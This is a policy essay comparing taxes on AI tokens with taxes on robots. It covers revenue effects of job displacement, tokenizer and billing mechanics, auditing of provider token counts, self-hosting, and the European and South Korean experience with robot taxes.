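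Revenue in dollars would still grow with the economy, which would be about 16% larger after three decades in that scenario. But demands on the budget would probably grow too. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Congress has generally kept spending outside the largest benefit programs roughly stable relative to GDP.

Debt falls further when the extra income goes to the top fifth, because those households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households. Payroll tax raises less in this case, because more earnings are above the cap on Social Security tax. The overall budget could therefore improve while Social Security's funding got weaker.

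Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that debt falls most when income shifts from labor to capital. In the estimates, that scenario only ties with two others, even though it assumes twice as much extra growth. If its gains went to both labor and capital in the top fifth, debt would fall by 94 percentage points instead of 49, to 81% of GDP. The 45-point difference is due to the lighter tax on capital.

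None of these four estimates includes new help for displaced workers. In the last scenario, about 10 million fewer people would have jobs by the end. Paying $20,000 a year to that many people would cost about $200 billion, nearly as much as the revenue gain in the Yale estimate for 2030. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different models and different years, but it suggests that such support could use up a gain of that size.

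### Where revenue could fall

Gates's prediction is most plausible if AI displaces workers without adding much to growth. Taxes on profits then wouldn't rise enough to replace the lost taxes on wages, as in the $53,825 example. Dynan and colleagues mostly rule this out by assumption. In their third scenario, the people who keep their jobs work more hours or become more skilled, so the job losses don't reduce output. In the fourth, extra investment makes up for the lost work. They acknowledge that debt would fall by less if the lost work lowered GDP. In the Windfall Trust's worst case, which Bloomberg Government reports, displacement cuts tax revenue in developed countries by 15%. For the US federal government, that would be about $840 billion a year.

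Revenue could also fall short during rapid growth if the gains don't show up as taxable income. Korinek and Lockwood describe a hypothetical future in which AI systems run AI companies by themselves, reinvest most of the surplus and leave little taxable profit. Fast-growing companies can already reduce their taxable profit by expensing their investments.

AI companies with large profits may report them abroad. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that multinational AI companies can transfer ownership of their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The country where the customers live then loses the tax revenue.

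Countries that use AI but have no major AI companies are the worst placed. Suppose an employer in one of them replaces the $50,000 worker with a $40,000 subscription to an American model, and that the country's tax rates match those in the US. The employer's profit rises by $13,825, on which it pays $2,903 in corporate tax. The country loses $12,650 in taxes on work and recovers less than a quarter of it. Any tax on the AI company's profit from the subscription goes to the US or to wherever the company books that profit.

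The US would receive many such payments, because most of the leading AI companies are American. Gates bases his argument on the US tax system, but his prediction about revenue better fits countries that import AI.

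## How a tax on AI tokens would work

A token tax could use the counts AI companies already record for each request, but those counts depend partly on how a company builds its model, and outsiders can't easily check them. Both problems are worse for a fixed charge per token than for a tax on the price.

### How text becomes tokens

Before a model reads a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. The developer usually builds this list by finding which strings turn up most often in a large sample of text. A common word such as "tax" is one token, while a rare word may take three or four. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rough rule for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. By that rule, Gates's essay of nearly 6,000 words is about 8,000 tokens.

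Each developer makes its own list of tokens, so the same sentence can have different token counts in two models. A developer can also change its list, as Anthropic did on June 30, 2026, when it released Claude Sonnet 5 with a new tokenizer. *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (Willison, 2026) compares token counts for the same documents under the old and new versions.

| Document | Tokens in Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens in Sonnet 5 | Change |
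|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,341 | +42% |
| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | +33% |
| The same, simplified Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | +1% |
| A file of Python code, 4,279 lines | 44,014 | 56,113 | +27% |

Anthropic kept its standard price of $3 per million input tokens, apart from an introductory discount. At that price, the cost of having the model read the English declaration rose from 0.7 cents to 1 cent. A per-unit tax on the same text would also have risen by 42%.

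Anthropic had already made nearly the same change in Claude Opus 4.7. It said the new tokenizer improved how the model processed text but used up to 35% more tokens for the same input. Some users measured larger increases, including one developer who found 47% more tokens in technical documentation, according to The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6*. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville looked at customers of the model marketplace OpenRouter who had switched from the previous version and found that their actual costs rose by 12% to 27%, except on short prompts.

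A common objection to taxing tokens is that the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) repeats an estimate by Dave Friedman, a critic of the idea, that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English and some less common languages take 10 to 15 times as many. Willison's counts show a much smaller gap for Chinese, 42% with the old tokenizer and under 1% with the new one, but the Spanish declaration still takes 42% more tokens than the English one. Under a per-unit tax, a Spanish speaker would therefore pay 42% more tax than an English speaker to have a model read the same document, even though the difference is unrelated to jobs.

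### From tokens to a bill

Providers usually charge more per token for output, which the model writes, than for input, which it reads. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Summarizing an 8,000-token contract in 500 tokens therefore costs 8 cents for the input and 2.5 cents for the output.

Many models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI bills for this reasoning as output but hides its text from the customer. In an example from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a 75-token prompt leads to 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are hidden reasoning. Harder problems can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The same question can also produce very different counts, because the customer can set how much effort the model makes. OpenAI reports the number of hidden tokens, but the customer cannot recount them.

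The same document can also count many times. If an employee asks ten questions about the 8,000-token contract, the provider usually has to process the contract with each question. The resulting 80,000 input tokens would cost 80 cents at GPT-6 Astra's full price. Providers can store text they have recently processed, which is called caching, and charge less to reuse it. OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to store the contract the first time and $1 per million to reuse it, which reduces the cost to 17 cents. A token tax would need a rule for whether reused tokens count. If they all did, a per-unit tax of 50 cents per million would add 4 cents, which is 5% of the full-price bill but 23% of the discounted one.

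Some AI use has no token price. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for its GPT-Live voice sessions, plus any use of other models. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and 8 cents for each hour a hosted AI agent runs. ChatGPT subscribers pay a monthly fee. If the tax were a percentage of token charges only, providers would have a reason to lower those charges and raise the others. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use, which would avoid this problem.

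### Who could be charged

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) says the taxpayer could be the developer of a model, the business that deploys it or the owner of the data center. It says the choice depends on who should bear the cost, whose payments would be easiest to administer, and whose behavior the government wants to change.

Collecting the tax from the companies that bill for AI would be more practical than collecting it from millions of people and businesses. The company that sends the bill isn't always the developer. Customers can buy access to Claude from Anthropic, or from Amazon or Google, which send their own invoices. Anthropic also sells through Amazon's online marketplace, where it calculates the price of the tokens, subtracts any discount and converts the result into "Claude Consumption Units" worth one cent each. Amazon's billing system doesn't receive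 the token count, and the customer's bill shows only the number of units. Amazon could calculate a percentage tax from that bill, but it would need the token count from Anthropic to calculate a tax based on the number of tokens.

In May 2026, investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, according to Digital Today. He would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices, to avoid holding back innovation. Cuban mainly wanted to save electricity. He argued that the tax would push providers to use fewer tokens through better tokenizers, more caching and smarter routing of requests.

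A provider can lower its token count with a new tokenizer, though, without doing less work for its customers. Irwin and colleagues aren't troubled by this, because they expect more efficient tokenizers to save energy. But Anthropic's 2026 tokenizer change raised token counts. The company accepted the increase because the new tokenizer made the model better, and a per-unit tax would have penalized that improvement.

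Customers would probably pay part of the tax through higher prices, no matter who sends the money to the government. Irwin and colleagues say economists still need to study how large that share would be.

### A fixed sum or a share of the price

Cuban's maximum tax of 50 cents per million tokens is small relative to the price of the best models but large relative to the price of the cheapest. The table compares it with a 5% tax, using OpenAI's prices for the GPT-6 models and the price given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

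| Model | Input price per million tokens | 50-cent tax as share of input price | Output price per million tokens | 50-cent tax as share of output price | 5% tax per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | 5% | $50 | 1% | 50 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | 6.25% | $40 | 1.25% | 40 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | 25% | $10 | 5% | 10 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | 500% | $0.50 | 100% | 0.5 cents |

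The per-unit tax would be heaviest on simple jobs that a cheap model can do and on jobs that involve a lot of reading. A company that uses GPT-6 Luna to sort customer emails would pay several times as much in tax as it pays OpenAI, while the tax would add little to the costs of a company that uses GPT-6 Astra to write software.

Falling prices make this worse. OpenAI priced GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 per million input tokens, according to the announcement Willison (2026) quoted on June 26. On July 30, it cut the price to 20 cents. The model's replacement, GPT-6 Luna, came out on September 22 at 10 cents (Yotta Labs, 2026). In under three months, a fixed tax of 50 cents per million tokens would have risen from 50% of the price to 250% and then to 500%. A 5% tax would have fallen from 5 cents per million tokens to half a cent.

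Prices for the most capable models have moved less consistently. GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much at its September launch as OpenAI's previous flagship, so a 50-cent tax would have dropped from 10% of the input price to 5%. OpenAI's *Compare models* now lists $8 for the company's most capable model, which would make the tax 6.25%. The price of a given level of ability has fallen reliably. In GeekWire, Etzioni cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

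Etzioni objects that a token tax would tie the safety net to a number that falls every year while job losses rise. Under a percentage tax, the amount collected on each token does fall as prices fall. At 5%, a million tokens of GPT-3.5 quality would have brought in $1 at the start of that period and about a third of a cent at the end. But total revenue also depends on how many tokens people buy, so it would have fallen only if purchases had grown less than about 280-fold.

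Friedman argues that a per-unit tax would either become confiscatory as prices fell or, if Congress lowered it along with prices, shrink to almost nothing. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports his estimate that prices fall roughly 200-fold a year. The Stanford figures work out to about 19-fold a year, still far too fast for a legislature to match by changing the rate. A percentage tax adjusts to prices automatically, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on token charges in the spring of 2026.

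A percentage tax can only be charged on tokens that have a price. A company that runs its own model inside its search engine or office software may sell no tokens, and its customers may pay one fee for everything. A per-unit tax could in principle cover that use, since the model processes tokens whether or not anyone buys them. But without invoices to check against, the tax authority would depend entirely on the company's own count.

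### Tokens and lost jobs

Etzioni argues that tokens don't measure job displacement, because a high school class working through calculus with an AI tutor uses them continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person call center "might burn relatively few." The tax would then be heaviest on the kind of use that Gates wants to protect.

The call center would probably use more tokens than the class. If 30 students each spend an hour with the tutor on 180 school days, they use it for 5,400 hours a year. Forty call-center workers who each spend six hours a day on calls, 250 days a year, handle 60,000 hours of conversation. If an hour of conversation takes 100,000 tokens in both cases (a guess, but a tutor and a customer service system do similar things), the class uses 540 million tokens and the call center uses 6 billion. At 50 cents per million, the class would owe $270 and the call center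 $3,000.

Etzioni's point still holds with these figures. Twelve such classes would owe more tax than the call center, though they put nobody out of work. The call center's $3,000 comes to $75 for each lost job, while the government used to collect $7,650 in payroll tax on a $50,000 salary.

A percentage tax doesn't track the lost jobs any better. If nearly all the tokens were input, the call center would pay about $60,000 a year for GPT-6 Astra and owe $3,000 at a rate of 5%. If GPT-6 Luna could handle the calls, the call center would pay $600 and owe $30. The same 40 people would be out of work either way, but the call center would owe less tax if it could replace them with a cheaper model. If it used OpenAI's voice service, the sessions would cost another $180,000 at 5 cents a minute, and a tax on tokens alone wouldn't apply to that charge.

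The number of tokens a job takes also changes over time. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens. If a later model handled each call with half the tokens, a per-unit tax on the call center would fall by half, even though none of the lost jobs had come back.

The best reason to tax tokens comes from The AI Daily Brief, which notes that providers already meter them, whereas nobody meters the work that AI takes over. That is enough to justify a tax meant to raise money from AI use in general, but it supports Gates's tax less well because he also wants to discourage companies from replacing people.

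### Checking the provider's count

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing a percentage of what the provider bills for tokens, with exemptions for business use and for AI companies with revenue below a set threshold. The AI company would owe the tax, but the cloud company whose machines run the model would check the number of tokens and report to the government how much tax is due.

The scheme is designed to catch a provider that reports fewer tokens to the government than it bills to customers. The provider's cloud company would keep its own record of token use, which the tax authority could compare with the provider's. Cloud companies already log how much computing power a customer uses and whether it goes to training models or running them. They would have to add token counts without exposing private conversations.

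A provider could mislead an auditor who sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The same text can have more than one valid token count, because a tokenizer could split "taxation" into "tax" and "ation" or into smaller pieces. The provider could also run a cheaper model than it claims. Hidden reasoning is even harder to check. In OpenAI's example, the auditor would see 162 output tokens and have to estimate the other 1,024, which were used for reasoning.

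If the authority can't trust the token count, it would instead charge a standard rate based on the average number of tokens that type of model uses per run. Irwin and colleagues take this idea from Norway, which uses standard rates to limit tax evasion. An independent commission would keep the averages up to date and set separate rates for different languages. The authority would still need to know which model had run.

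Providers could probably exploit the standard rate as well. If the authority applied it whenever a count failed, a provider whose customers use more tokens than average would pay less tax when its count failed. Irwin and colleagues suggest applying the rate when a provider reports fewer tokens than some threshold, but a provider could then report slightly more than the threshold.

As a last resort, the law would require the provider to show outside auditors how its model generates text. This should settle the token count, but Irwin and colleagues expect this requirement to be much harder to pass because it could expose trade secrets.

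They acknowledge that outside audits and standard rates are still unsolved, so for now the government would have to use their last resort, inspecting the provider from within. They recommend research on watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output that could confirm the token count and the model used. They also recommend work on secure areas of computer chips that could certify what a machine had run.

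The scheme also assumes that the cloud company is independent of the model developer, but Google develops models and runs them in its own data centers. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to such a company, which would in effect have to audit itself.

A simple percentage tax may not require a token count, because a tax authority can check a provider's revenue against its invoices and bank records, as it does for a sales tax. The authority would need the count if the tax were charged per token, or if the rate varied by model and language, as Irwin and colleagues propose.

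### Self-hosted and foreign models

Self-hosting avoids both the bill and the cloud company's check, and Irwin and colleagues list it as another unsolved problem. They suggest an international registry of advanced AI chips and monitoring built into the chips themselves. These measures might help find a large private data center, but they would do little about laptops and phones, which Etzioni points out can already run models.

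Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, objected to Cuban's proposal partly because the government would build a system to track all AI use and punish people who didn't report it. A tax on sales wouldn't need such a system, but one that also covered self-hosted models probably would.

The type of tax affects how many companies would self-host. Suppose a company uses 10 billion input tokens a month on GPT-6 Luna, at a cost of $1,000. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add $5,000 a month, which might well pay for its own machines. A 5% tax would add $50, too little to justify buying a server. On GPT-6 Astra, the same tokens would cost $100,000 and either tax would add $5,000. The per-unit tax therefore gives companies the strongest reason to self-host when they use cheaper models for simple jobs. Switching is probably easiest for those jobs, since a free model is more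 likely to be able to do them. The AI Daily Brief says that large firms could negotiate discounts or self-host, while smaller firms would have to pay the full tax.

Luckey shares Etzioni's worry that customers would switch to foreign models. How justified the worry is depends on how an American company gets the foreign model. It could buy tokens directly from a provider in China. The US could order that provider to pay the tax but might struggle to enforce the order. The company could also download and host an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. Or it could buy access to the same Chinese model from an American cloud company, which could owe the tax like any other American seller.

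Cuban's exemption for open-source models could make even that last option tax-free, while customers of OpenAI and Anthropic would pay up to 50 cents per million tokens. His plan would then favor Chinese open-weight models, unlike a tax on all commercial sellers.

Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were already making it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. OpenAI had just cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 cents, to 20 cents, and credited more efficient systems. A 50-cent tax would have offset more than half of that cut. The pressure on prices suggests that customers saw the Chinese models as an alternative, though it doesn't show how many had switched.

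Some customers would stay despite a small tax. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 10% extra on newer models to keep a customer's data processing in a chosen region, such as the United States. A bank or hospital that pays this premium for legal or security reasons is unlikely to send its data to China to avoid a 5% tax.

For countries that import AI, Irwin and colleagues see a big advantage in charging the tax where the customer is, because those countries could then collect it even if the model ran abroad. If the tax covered business use, a 10% rate on a $40,000 AI subscription would raise $4,000, about a third of the $12,650 in taxes that such a country loses when the subscription replaces a $50,000 worker.

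Wossnig seems to disagree. In his simulated economy, token and compute taxes largely miss the profits that flow to foreign owners of AI, but a country can capture them by taxing AI companies' local revenue or by withholding tax from payments sent abroad. A percentage tax on tokens sold to local customers is very close to a tax on local revenue, though, so the disagreement may be mostly about what counts as a token tax. Either tax could anger the United States. Irwin and colleagues note that it threatened tariffs when European countries taxed the revenue of American internet companies, and they suggest that countries act in groups.

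### Taxing computing power instead

A compute tax would charge for the calculations that chips perform to train or run a model, regardless of how many tokens the model produces. Economist Simon Johnson has called it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation." Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* quotes this view and rejects it. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* warns that the tax would raise costs for useful work such as drug development and push data centers abroad. Irwin and colleagues concede that computing power may be easier to audit than tokens, but they prefer a token tax because the government could set different rates for different models. They also think tokens are a steadier measure of the work AI replaces. In their example, a model writes 1,000 tokens of code for a website, and its developer then finds a way to do this with half the calculations.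 The code replaces as much human work as before, but the compute tax falls by half. They say the token tax would stay the same, which is true of a per-unit tax. However, they propose a percentage tax, which would also fall if the developer passed its savings on to customers. They are open to combining the two taxes, which could help with self-hosted models, since a company that runs its own model sells no tokens but still needs chips.

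## How taxing robots differs from taxing tokens

Tokens are easy to count but hard to connect to lost jobs. A robot on an assembly line is often easier to connect to a lost job because it takes a particular worker's place, but robots are harder to count because a tax authority would first have to decide which machines are robots.

### What counts as a robot

The usual technical definition of a robot comes from an international standard, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), which defines it as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". That is a machine with powered moving parts that follows a program and travels, handles things or puts them in place. It must do some of this by sensing its surroundings, without a person stepping in.

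| Machine | Robot under ISO's definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | Yes | It moves a welding gun into position by itself |
| Dishwasher | Probably not | It follows a program and has moving parts, but it sprays dishes rather than handling them |
| Self-checkout | No | The customer moves the goods, and the machine scans them and takes payment |
| Driverless truck | Yes | It travels under its own control |
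| Humanoid | Yes | It walks and handles objects |

ISO classifies machines by how they move, but a tax on lost jobs would need to classify them by the work they take over. If the tax used ISO's definition, a store would owe nothing for a self-checkout, even though it does much of a cashier's job. A company would owe the tax for a humanoid that greets visitors at a trade fair, even if it replaced nobody. If a restaurant bought an arm to load its dishwasher, the arm would count as a robot but the dishwasher wouldn't, though the dishwasher probably saves more work.

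A truck that finds its own way down a highway is plainly a robot, but a cart that follows a painted line across a warehouse may not have enough autonomy to count as one. A note in the draft revision of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), mentions driverless industrial trucks, which follow a fixed path using markers or outside guidance. A different ISO committee writes the standards for those trucks.

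The definition also excludes arms that a person steers from a distance, which ISO classes as "robotic devices" rather than robots. A warehouse could replace a local packer with such an arm and an operator in a country with lower wages, and owe no robot tax.

Congress could write its own list of machines, but it would still have to decide how to count them. "What counts as one robot?" asked Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, in Bloomberg Government. Two arms on a wheeled base could count as one, two or three robots, though economists who study robots usually count arms.

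What counts as one robot matters if the tax is a fixed sum per robot. Robots cost from $20,000 to $400,000, depending on size and function, according to *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026). A fixed tax of $2,000 would be 10% of the cheapest robot's price and 0.5% of the most expensive one's. If the law counted machines rather than arms, manufacturers could also reduce the tax by building one machine with four arms instead of four machines. Taxing a percentage of the price avoids both problems. Holtz-Eakin is also unsure what counts as one token, but the law could use the number of tokens on the provider's bill, at least for that provider's own models.

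### What each form of the tax needs to know

In 2017, Gates suggested taxing a robot at about the same level as the worker it replaced. According to the transcript Delaney published, Gates had been asked about a simpler tax on installing a robot in a factory. A government could also leave robots untaxed and let companies deduct less of the robots' cost.

These versions differ enormously in size. The average robot made in South Korea cost about $22,000 between 2017 and 2019. The table shows what the owner of one would pay over five years, assuming that it replaced a single worker on $50,000. (The price leaves out installation and programming, and few robots replace exactly one person.)

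| Form of tax | What the tax authority needs to know | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly charge equal to the worker's income and payroll tax | Whom the robot replaced and what that person would earn now | $63,250 |
| Yearly charge equal to the worker's payroll tax, both halves | The same | $38,250 |
| 10% tax on purchase | Whether the machine is a robot, and its price | $2,200 |
| Deduction spread over five years instead of taken at once | Whether the machine is a robot, and its price | About $420 |

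The largest charge is about 150 times the smallest, so two people who both support "a robot tax" may have very little in common.

In the World Economic Forum's *Taxing robots won't work, says Yanis Varoufakis*, the former Greek finance minister made three objections to the yearly charge. In his example, a farmer replaces his harvester driver with a robot and then owes the taxes the driver used to pay.

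Varoufakis objects that Ken's last salary soon goes out of date, because his pay would have changed had he stayed. Luke and the tax office would then dispute estimates of the change. A government could settle this by raising every reference salary in line with average wages, which would be arbitrary in individual cases but predictable.

The charge also fails when no person ever did the job. As more companies start out with robots, fewer machines will have a worker like Ken to compare them with. This problem is harder to fix, and it would treat competitors unfairly. An old farm that once employed drivers would pay the charge on its robots every year, while a new farm with identical machines would pay nothing.

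Varoufakis's last objection is that the harvester is also a machine and displaced far more farm labor than Nexus did, so he asks why only Nexus should pay. Gates could answer that he wants to slow the next round of job losses, and the people the harvester replaced left the fields long ago. Varoufakis considers whether Nexus differs because it is more autonomous, but says this would hold only if Nexus became conscious. That requirement is too strict, since ISO's definition of autonomy requires sensing and acting without human help, which engineers can test. But he is right that a machine's autonomy is a poor guide to how many people it put out of work.

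The government could tax the purchase of a robot without any information about the worker it replaces. But Varoufakis expects manufacturers to respond by building robots into equipment such as harvesters, so that nobody can separate the price of the robotic part from the rest. The government would then have to drop the tax or extend it to all equipment, which he thinks would cause an uproar.

Reducing a deduction is the easiest option to administer, because companies already list their equipment on their tax returns. If the reduction applies only to robots, it still needs a definition of a robot. But it can't cost a company more than the deduction was worth, and it costs nothing if the company never makes a taxable profit.

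### What Europe rejected

The European Parliament considered a robot tax in a report on civil law and robotics by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. The money would have gone into a fund to support and retrain workers whom industrial and service robots had displaced, according to New Atlas. Members removed the idea and passed the rest of the resolution on February 16, 2017, by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* gives the same count and quotes Delvaux's complaint that a coalition of the right had refused an open debate. (The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an online summary, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions.)

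Either way, the count is for the whole resolution and doesn't show how many members opposed the tax. Even if members had approved the tax, no one would have had to pay it, because the resolution was a recommendation to the European Commission, which could decline it if it gave reasons (Insurance Journal, *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars*, 2017).

The robot industry welcomed the rejection, and its trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, still opposes taxing robots. The federation argues that robots create jobs by raising productivity, and that governments should tax the profits from production tools rather than the tools themselves, according to Manufacturing Dive.

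### What South Korea did

Manufacturing Dive calls South Korea the first and only country to pass a robot tax. What the government actually did was reduce a subsidy. From 2002, companies that bought automation equipment could subtract part of the price from their corporate tax bill, on top of the normal deductions. In 2018, this credit fell from 5% to 3% of the price for medium-sized companies and from 3% to 1% for large ones. Small companies kept their 7%. (ITIF (2026) gives the cut for large companies as 7% to 3%, which is wrong.)

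A medium-sized company that bought a $100,000 robot therefore paid $2,000 more tax than before. An American company would lose close to that amount, about $1,900, if it had to spread its deduction over five years. Even after the change, the government was still subsidizing automation by Korean companies.

South Korea's "robot tax" was a cut to a tax credit for automation, and the press gave it that name. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, reported that the plan might help slow automation. But the new government of Moon Jae-in cut the credit as part of a wider program to reduce inequality and help small companies compete. The government also raised the top income tax rate and trimmed research credits for large companies. The automation credit covered much more than robots, including design computers, order-management software, automatic warehouses and chip-making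 equipment.

In *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025) used the change as a natural experiment and looked for its effect in several ways, using data from 2014 to 2021. A fuller version of the paper is the first chapter of Braun's dissertation.

Robot installations fell more in industries where more companies had lost part of the credit. For each extra percentage point of affected companies, an industry installed 33 fewer robots a year, about 4% of the earlier average. After the change, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots than predicted by the trend in the same industries in Japan, where companies also use many robots. An alternative calculation also showed a drop, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

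No data set shows which companies bought robots, so for individual companies Braun and her coauthors measured total investment in fixed assets such as machinery and software. They matched affected companies with similar unaffected ones and found that investment at the affected companies fell by about 3% of their total assets relative to the others. That is a big drop, since the average company in the sample invested 6% of its assets a year.

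The effect on jobs depended on how easily a company could get money. Smaller and younger companies, which usually find it harder to borrow, cut their investment by 5% or more of their assets and didn't add workers. Larger and older companies kept investing about as much as before and employed about 4% more people. Their total wage bill didn't rise significantly, which suggests that the new jobs were mostly low-paid. Across all affected companies, the change in employment was too small to distinguish from zero. The 2025 summary by Holtmann and colleagues reports an increase without mentioning this uncertainty.

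Kang, Lee and Quach found a similar pattern in a separate study, which Braun describes. Employment rose about 3.8% at companies with revenue between 50 billion and 200 billion won, while earnings per worker fell.

A 30% drop in installations is surprisingly large for a change worth 2% of the price. It is harder to explain because Kang and colleagues found in tax records that just under 25% of large companies used the credit. If only a quarter of the affected companies claimed it and the rest didn't change their plans, the claimants would have had to cut investment by about 12% of their assets, twice the sample's average investment. Other parts of the government's program, or the expectation of more to come, probably caused some of the drop. Braun and her coauthors themselves think the change affected companies' expectations of future policy.

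ITIF treats the result as a warning that robot taxes discourage a productive technology without creating jobs. But at the companies that could get money easily, sales rose by about 6% after the cut, and profits rose too. The researchers conclude that the credit had led these companies to buy robots that weren't worth the full price. That finding may not apply elsewhere. South Korea had 1,000 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2021, against a world average of 141, so its companies may have already automated the jobs where robots help most.

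The researchers prefer a tax system that treats all technologies alike and don't recommend a robot tax, though they say one might become useful if automation displaced workers on a large scale. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2025) rejects taxes on both robots and tokens and argues for a much larger credit, 10% for companies of every size and 25% for technologies the government considers strategic. It proposes using tax revenue from the resulting growth to pay for retraining.

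### The two taxes side by side

| | Robot tax | Token tax |
|---|---|---|
| What the company pays for | A machine that lasts for years | A service, metered with each use |
| Location | A known factory, warehouse or road vehicle | A data center in any country |
| Price trend | Korean average steady at about $22,000 from 2017 to 2019 | GPT-3.5-level AI fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens in under two years |
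| Work most affected | Manual work | Office work |
| Counting | Few and visible, but hard to define | Billions, recorded by the seller |
| Main ways to avoid it | Build the robot into another machine, or move the factory | Self-host, or buy from abroad |

A tax on buying robots would not apply to those already installed. Companies could also rush to buy robots before the tax began, then pay no tax for years. They can't stock up on AI use in the same way, so a token tax would affect their costs almost immediately.

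The timing of the tax also matters for small companies. A company would owe a robot tax when it is already spending a large sum on the robot, and the South Korean results suggest that companies short of cash would respond by investing less rather than by hiring. A company would pay a token tax in small amounts as it used AI, and would pay less if business slowed and it used less AI.

Once the law has defined what a robot is, robots are much easier to count than tokens. Nearly all major suppliers of industrial robots already report their sales to the International Federation of Robotics. According to its figures, companies in Asia installed 380,078 robots in 2021, while the call center in the earlier example would alone use 6 billion tokens a year. A tax inspector who doubts a company's robot count can visit the factory, even years later, but checking old token use depends on records that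 the provider may have deleted.

Robot prices also seem stable enough for a fixed charge to work. A $2,000 tax on the average Korean robot would have stayed at about 9% of its price from 2017 to 2019. A fixed tax on tokens would need constant revision.

Moving a factory is much harder than switching to a foreign AI model, so a small robot tax probably wouldn't drive many factories abroad. For a plant with 500 of the $22,000 robots, a 10% purchase tax comes to $1.1 million, paid once. A yearly charge equal to the taxes on 500 workers earning $50,000 each would be $6.3 million, which could well determine where a company builds its next plant. Losing a factory would also do more damage, because its remaining jobs would move with it, while a company that switches to a foreign model keeps its offices and remaining staff where they are. Even if no factory moved, domestic manufacturers would have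 to compete with imports from foreign plants that paid no robot tax.

The two taxes would mostly affect different workers. A robot tax would apply when a machine replaces a welder or a packer, and a token tax when a model replaces a clerk or a junior programmer. If Congress passed only one, that tax would discourage automation in one kind of work but not in the other.

Some evidence suggests that robots and AI have affected jobs differently so far. A paper from the Bank of Korea's research institute examined 8,771 companies with at least 50 regular employees. Employment growth was about 2% lower at companies that had introduced robots than at those that hadn't, while AI seemed to create some jobs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. But the AI those companies used was much less capable than today's, so this is weak evidence about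 how AI will affect jobs in the future.

### A warehouse robot in the cloud

Some machines would fall under both taxes. Suppose a warehouse buys a $100,000 robot that picks items off shelves. Software inside the robot moves the arm, but every ten seconds the robot sends a picture to an AI model in the cloud, which chooses the next item. If each request takes 1,000 tokens and the robot works 5,000 hours a year, it uses 1.8 billion tokens. Those tokens cost $3,600 a year at GPT-6 Sol's input price of $2 per million.

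A 10% purchase tax on this robot is $10,000. A token tax of 50 cents per million tokens adds $900 a year, or $4,500 over five years, while a 5% token tax adds $180 a year, or $900 over five years. The owner pays tax on both the robot and the tokens it uses, much as a driver pays tax on both a car and its fuel.

The overlap grows if the tax law uses ISO's definition of a robot, which includes the control system's hardware and software. The cloud model helps control the robot, so a tax authority could count the $3,600 a year as part of the robot's price. The purchase tax would then add another $1,800 over five years on tokens already subject to the token tax.

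Owners could avoid the token tax by running a model on the robot itself, without changing how many people the warehouse needs. Suppose the manufacturer can add a chip that runs a similar model for an extra $3,000. The purchase tax would rise by $300, but the owner would no longer pay the token tax. Over five years, the owner would save $4,200 in tax if the token tax is 50 cents per million tokens, or $600 if it is 5% of the price.

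A manufacturer could also sell the robot for $60,000 and charge $8,000 a year for the software that runs it. The buyer still pays $100,000 over five years, but the purchase tax falls from $10,000 to $6,000. If the software fee is a flat subscription rather than a charge for tokens, the token tax may not apply to it either.

Congress could prevent the double charge by letting the owner subtract any token tax from the robot tax. It would have more reason to do so under Gates's later idea of charging payroll tax on a machine's work, because an owner who already pays $7,650 a year in place of the packer's payroll tax would otherwise also pay a token tax for replacing the same packer.

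### Why Etzioni would tax robots but not tokens

Etzioni supports the robot tax because of the payroll tax and the write-off, but he rejects a token tax, which he compares in GeekWire to taxing keystrokes. His main reasons are that token use doesn't track job displacement and that the tax would be hard to collect.

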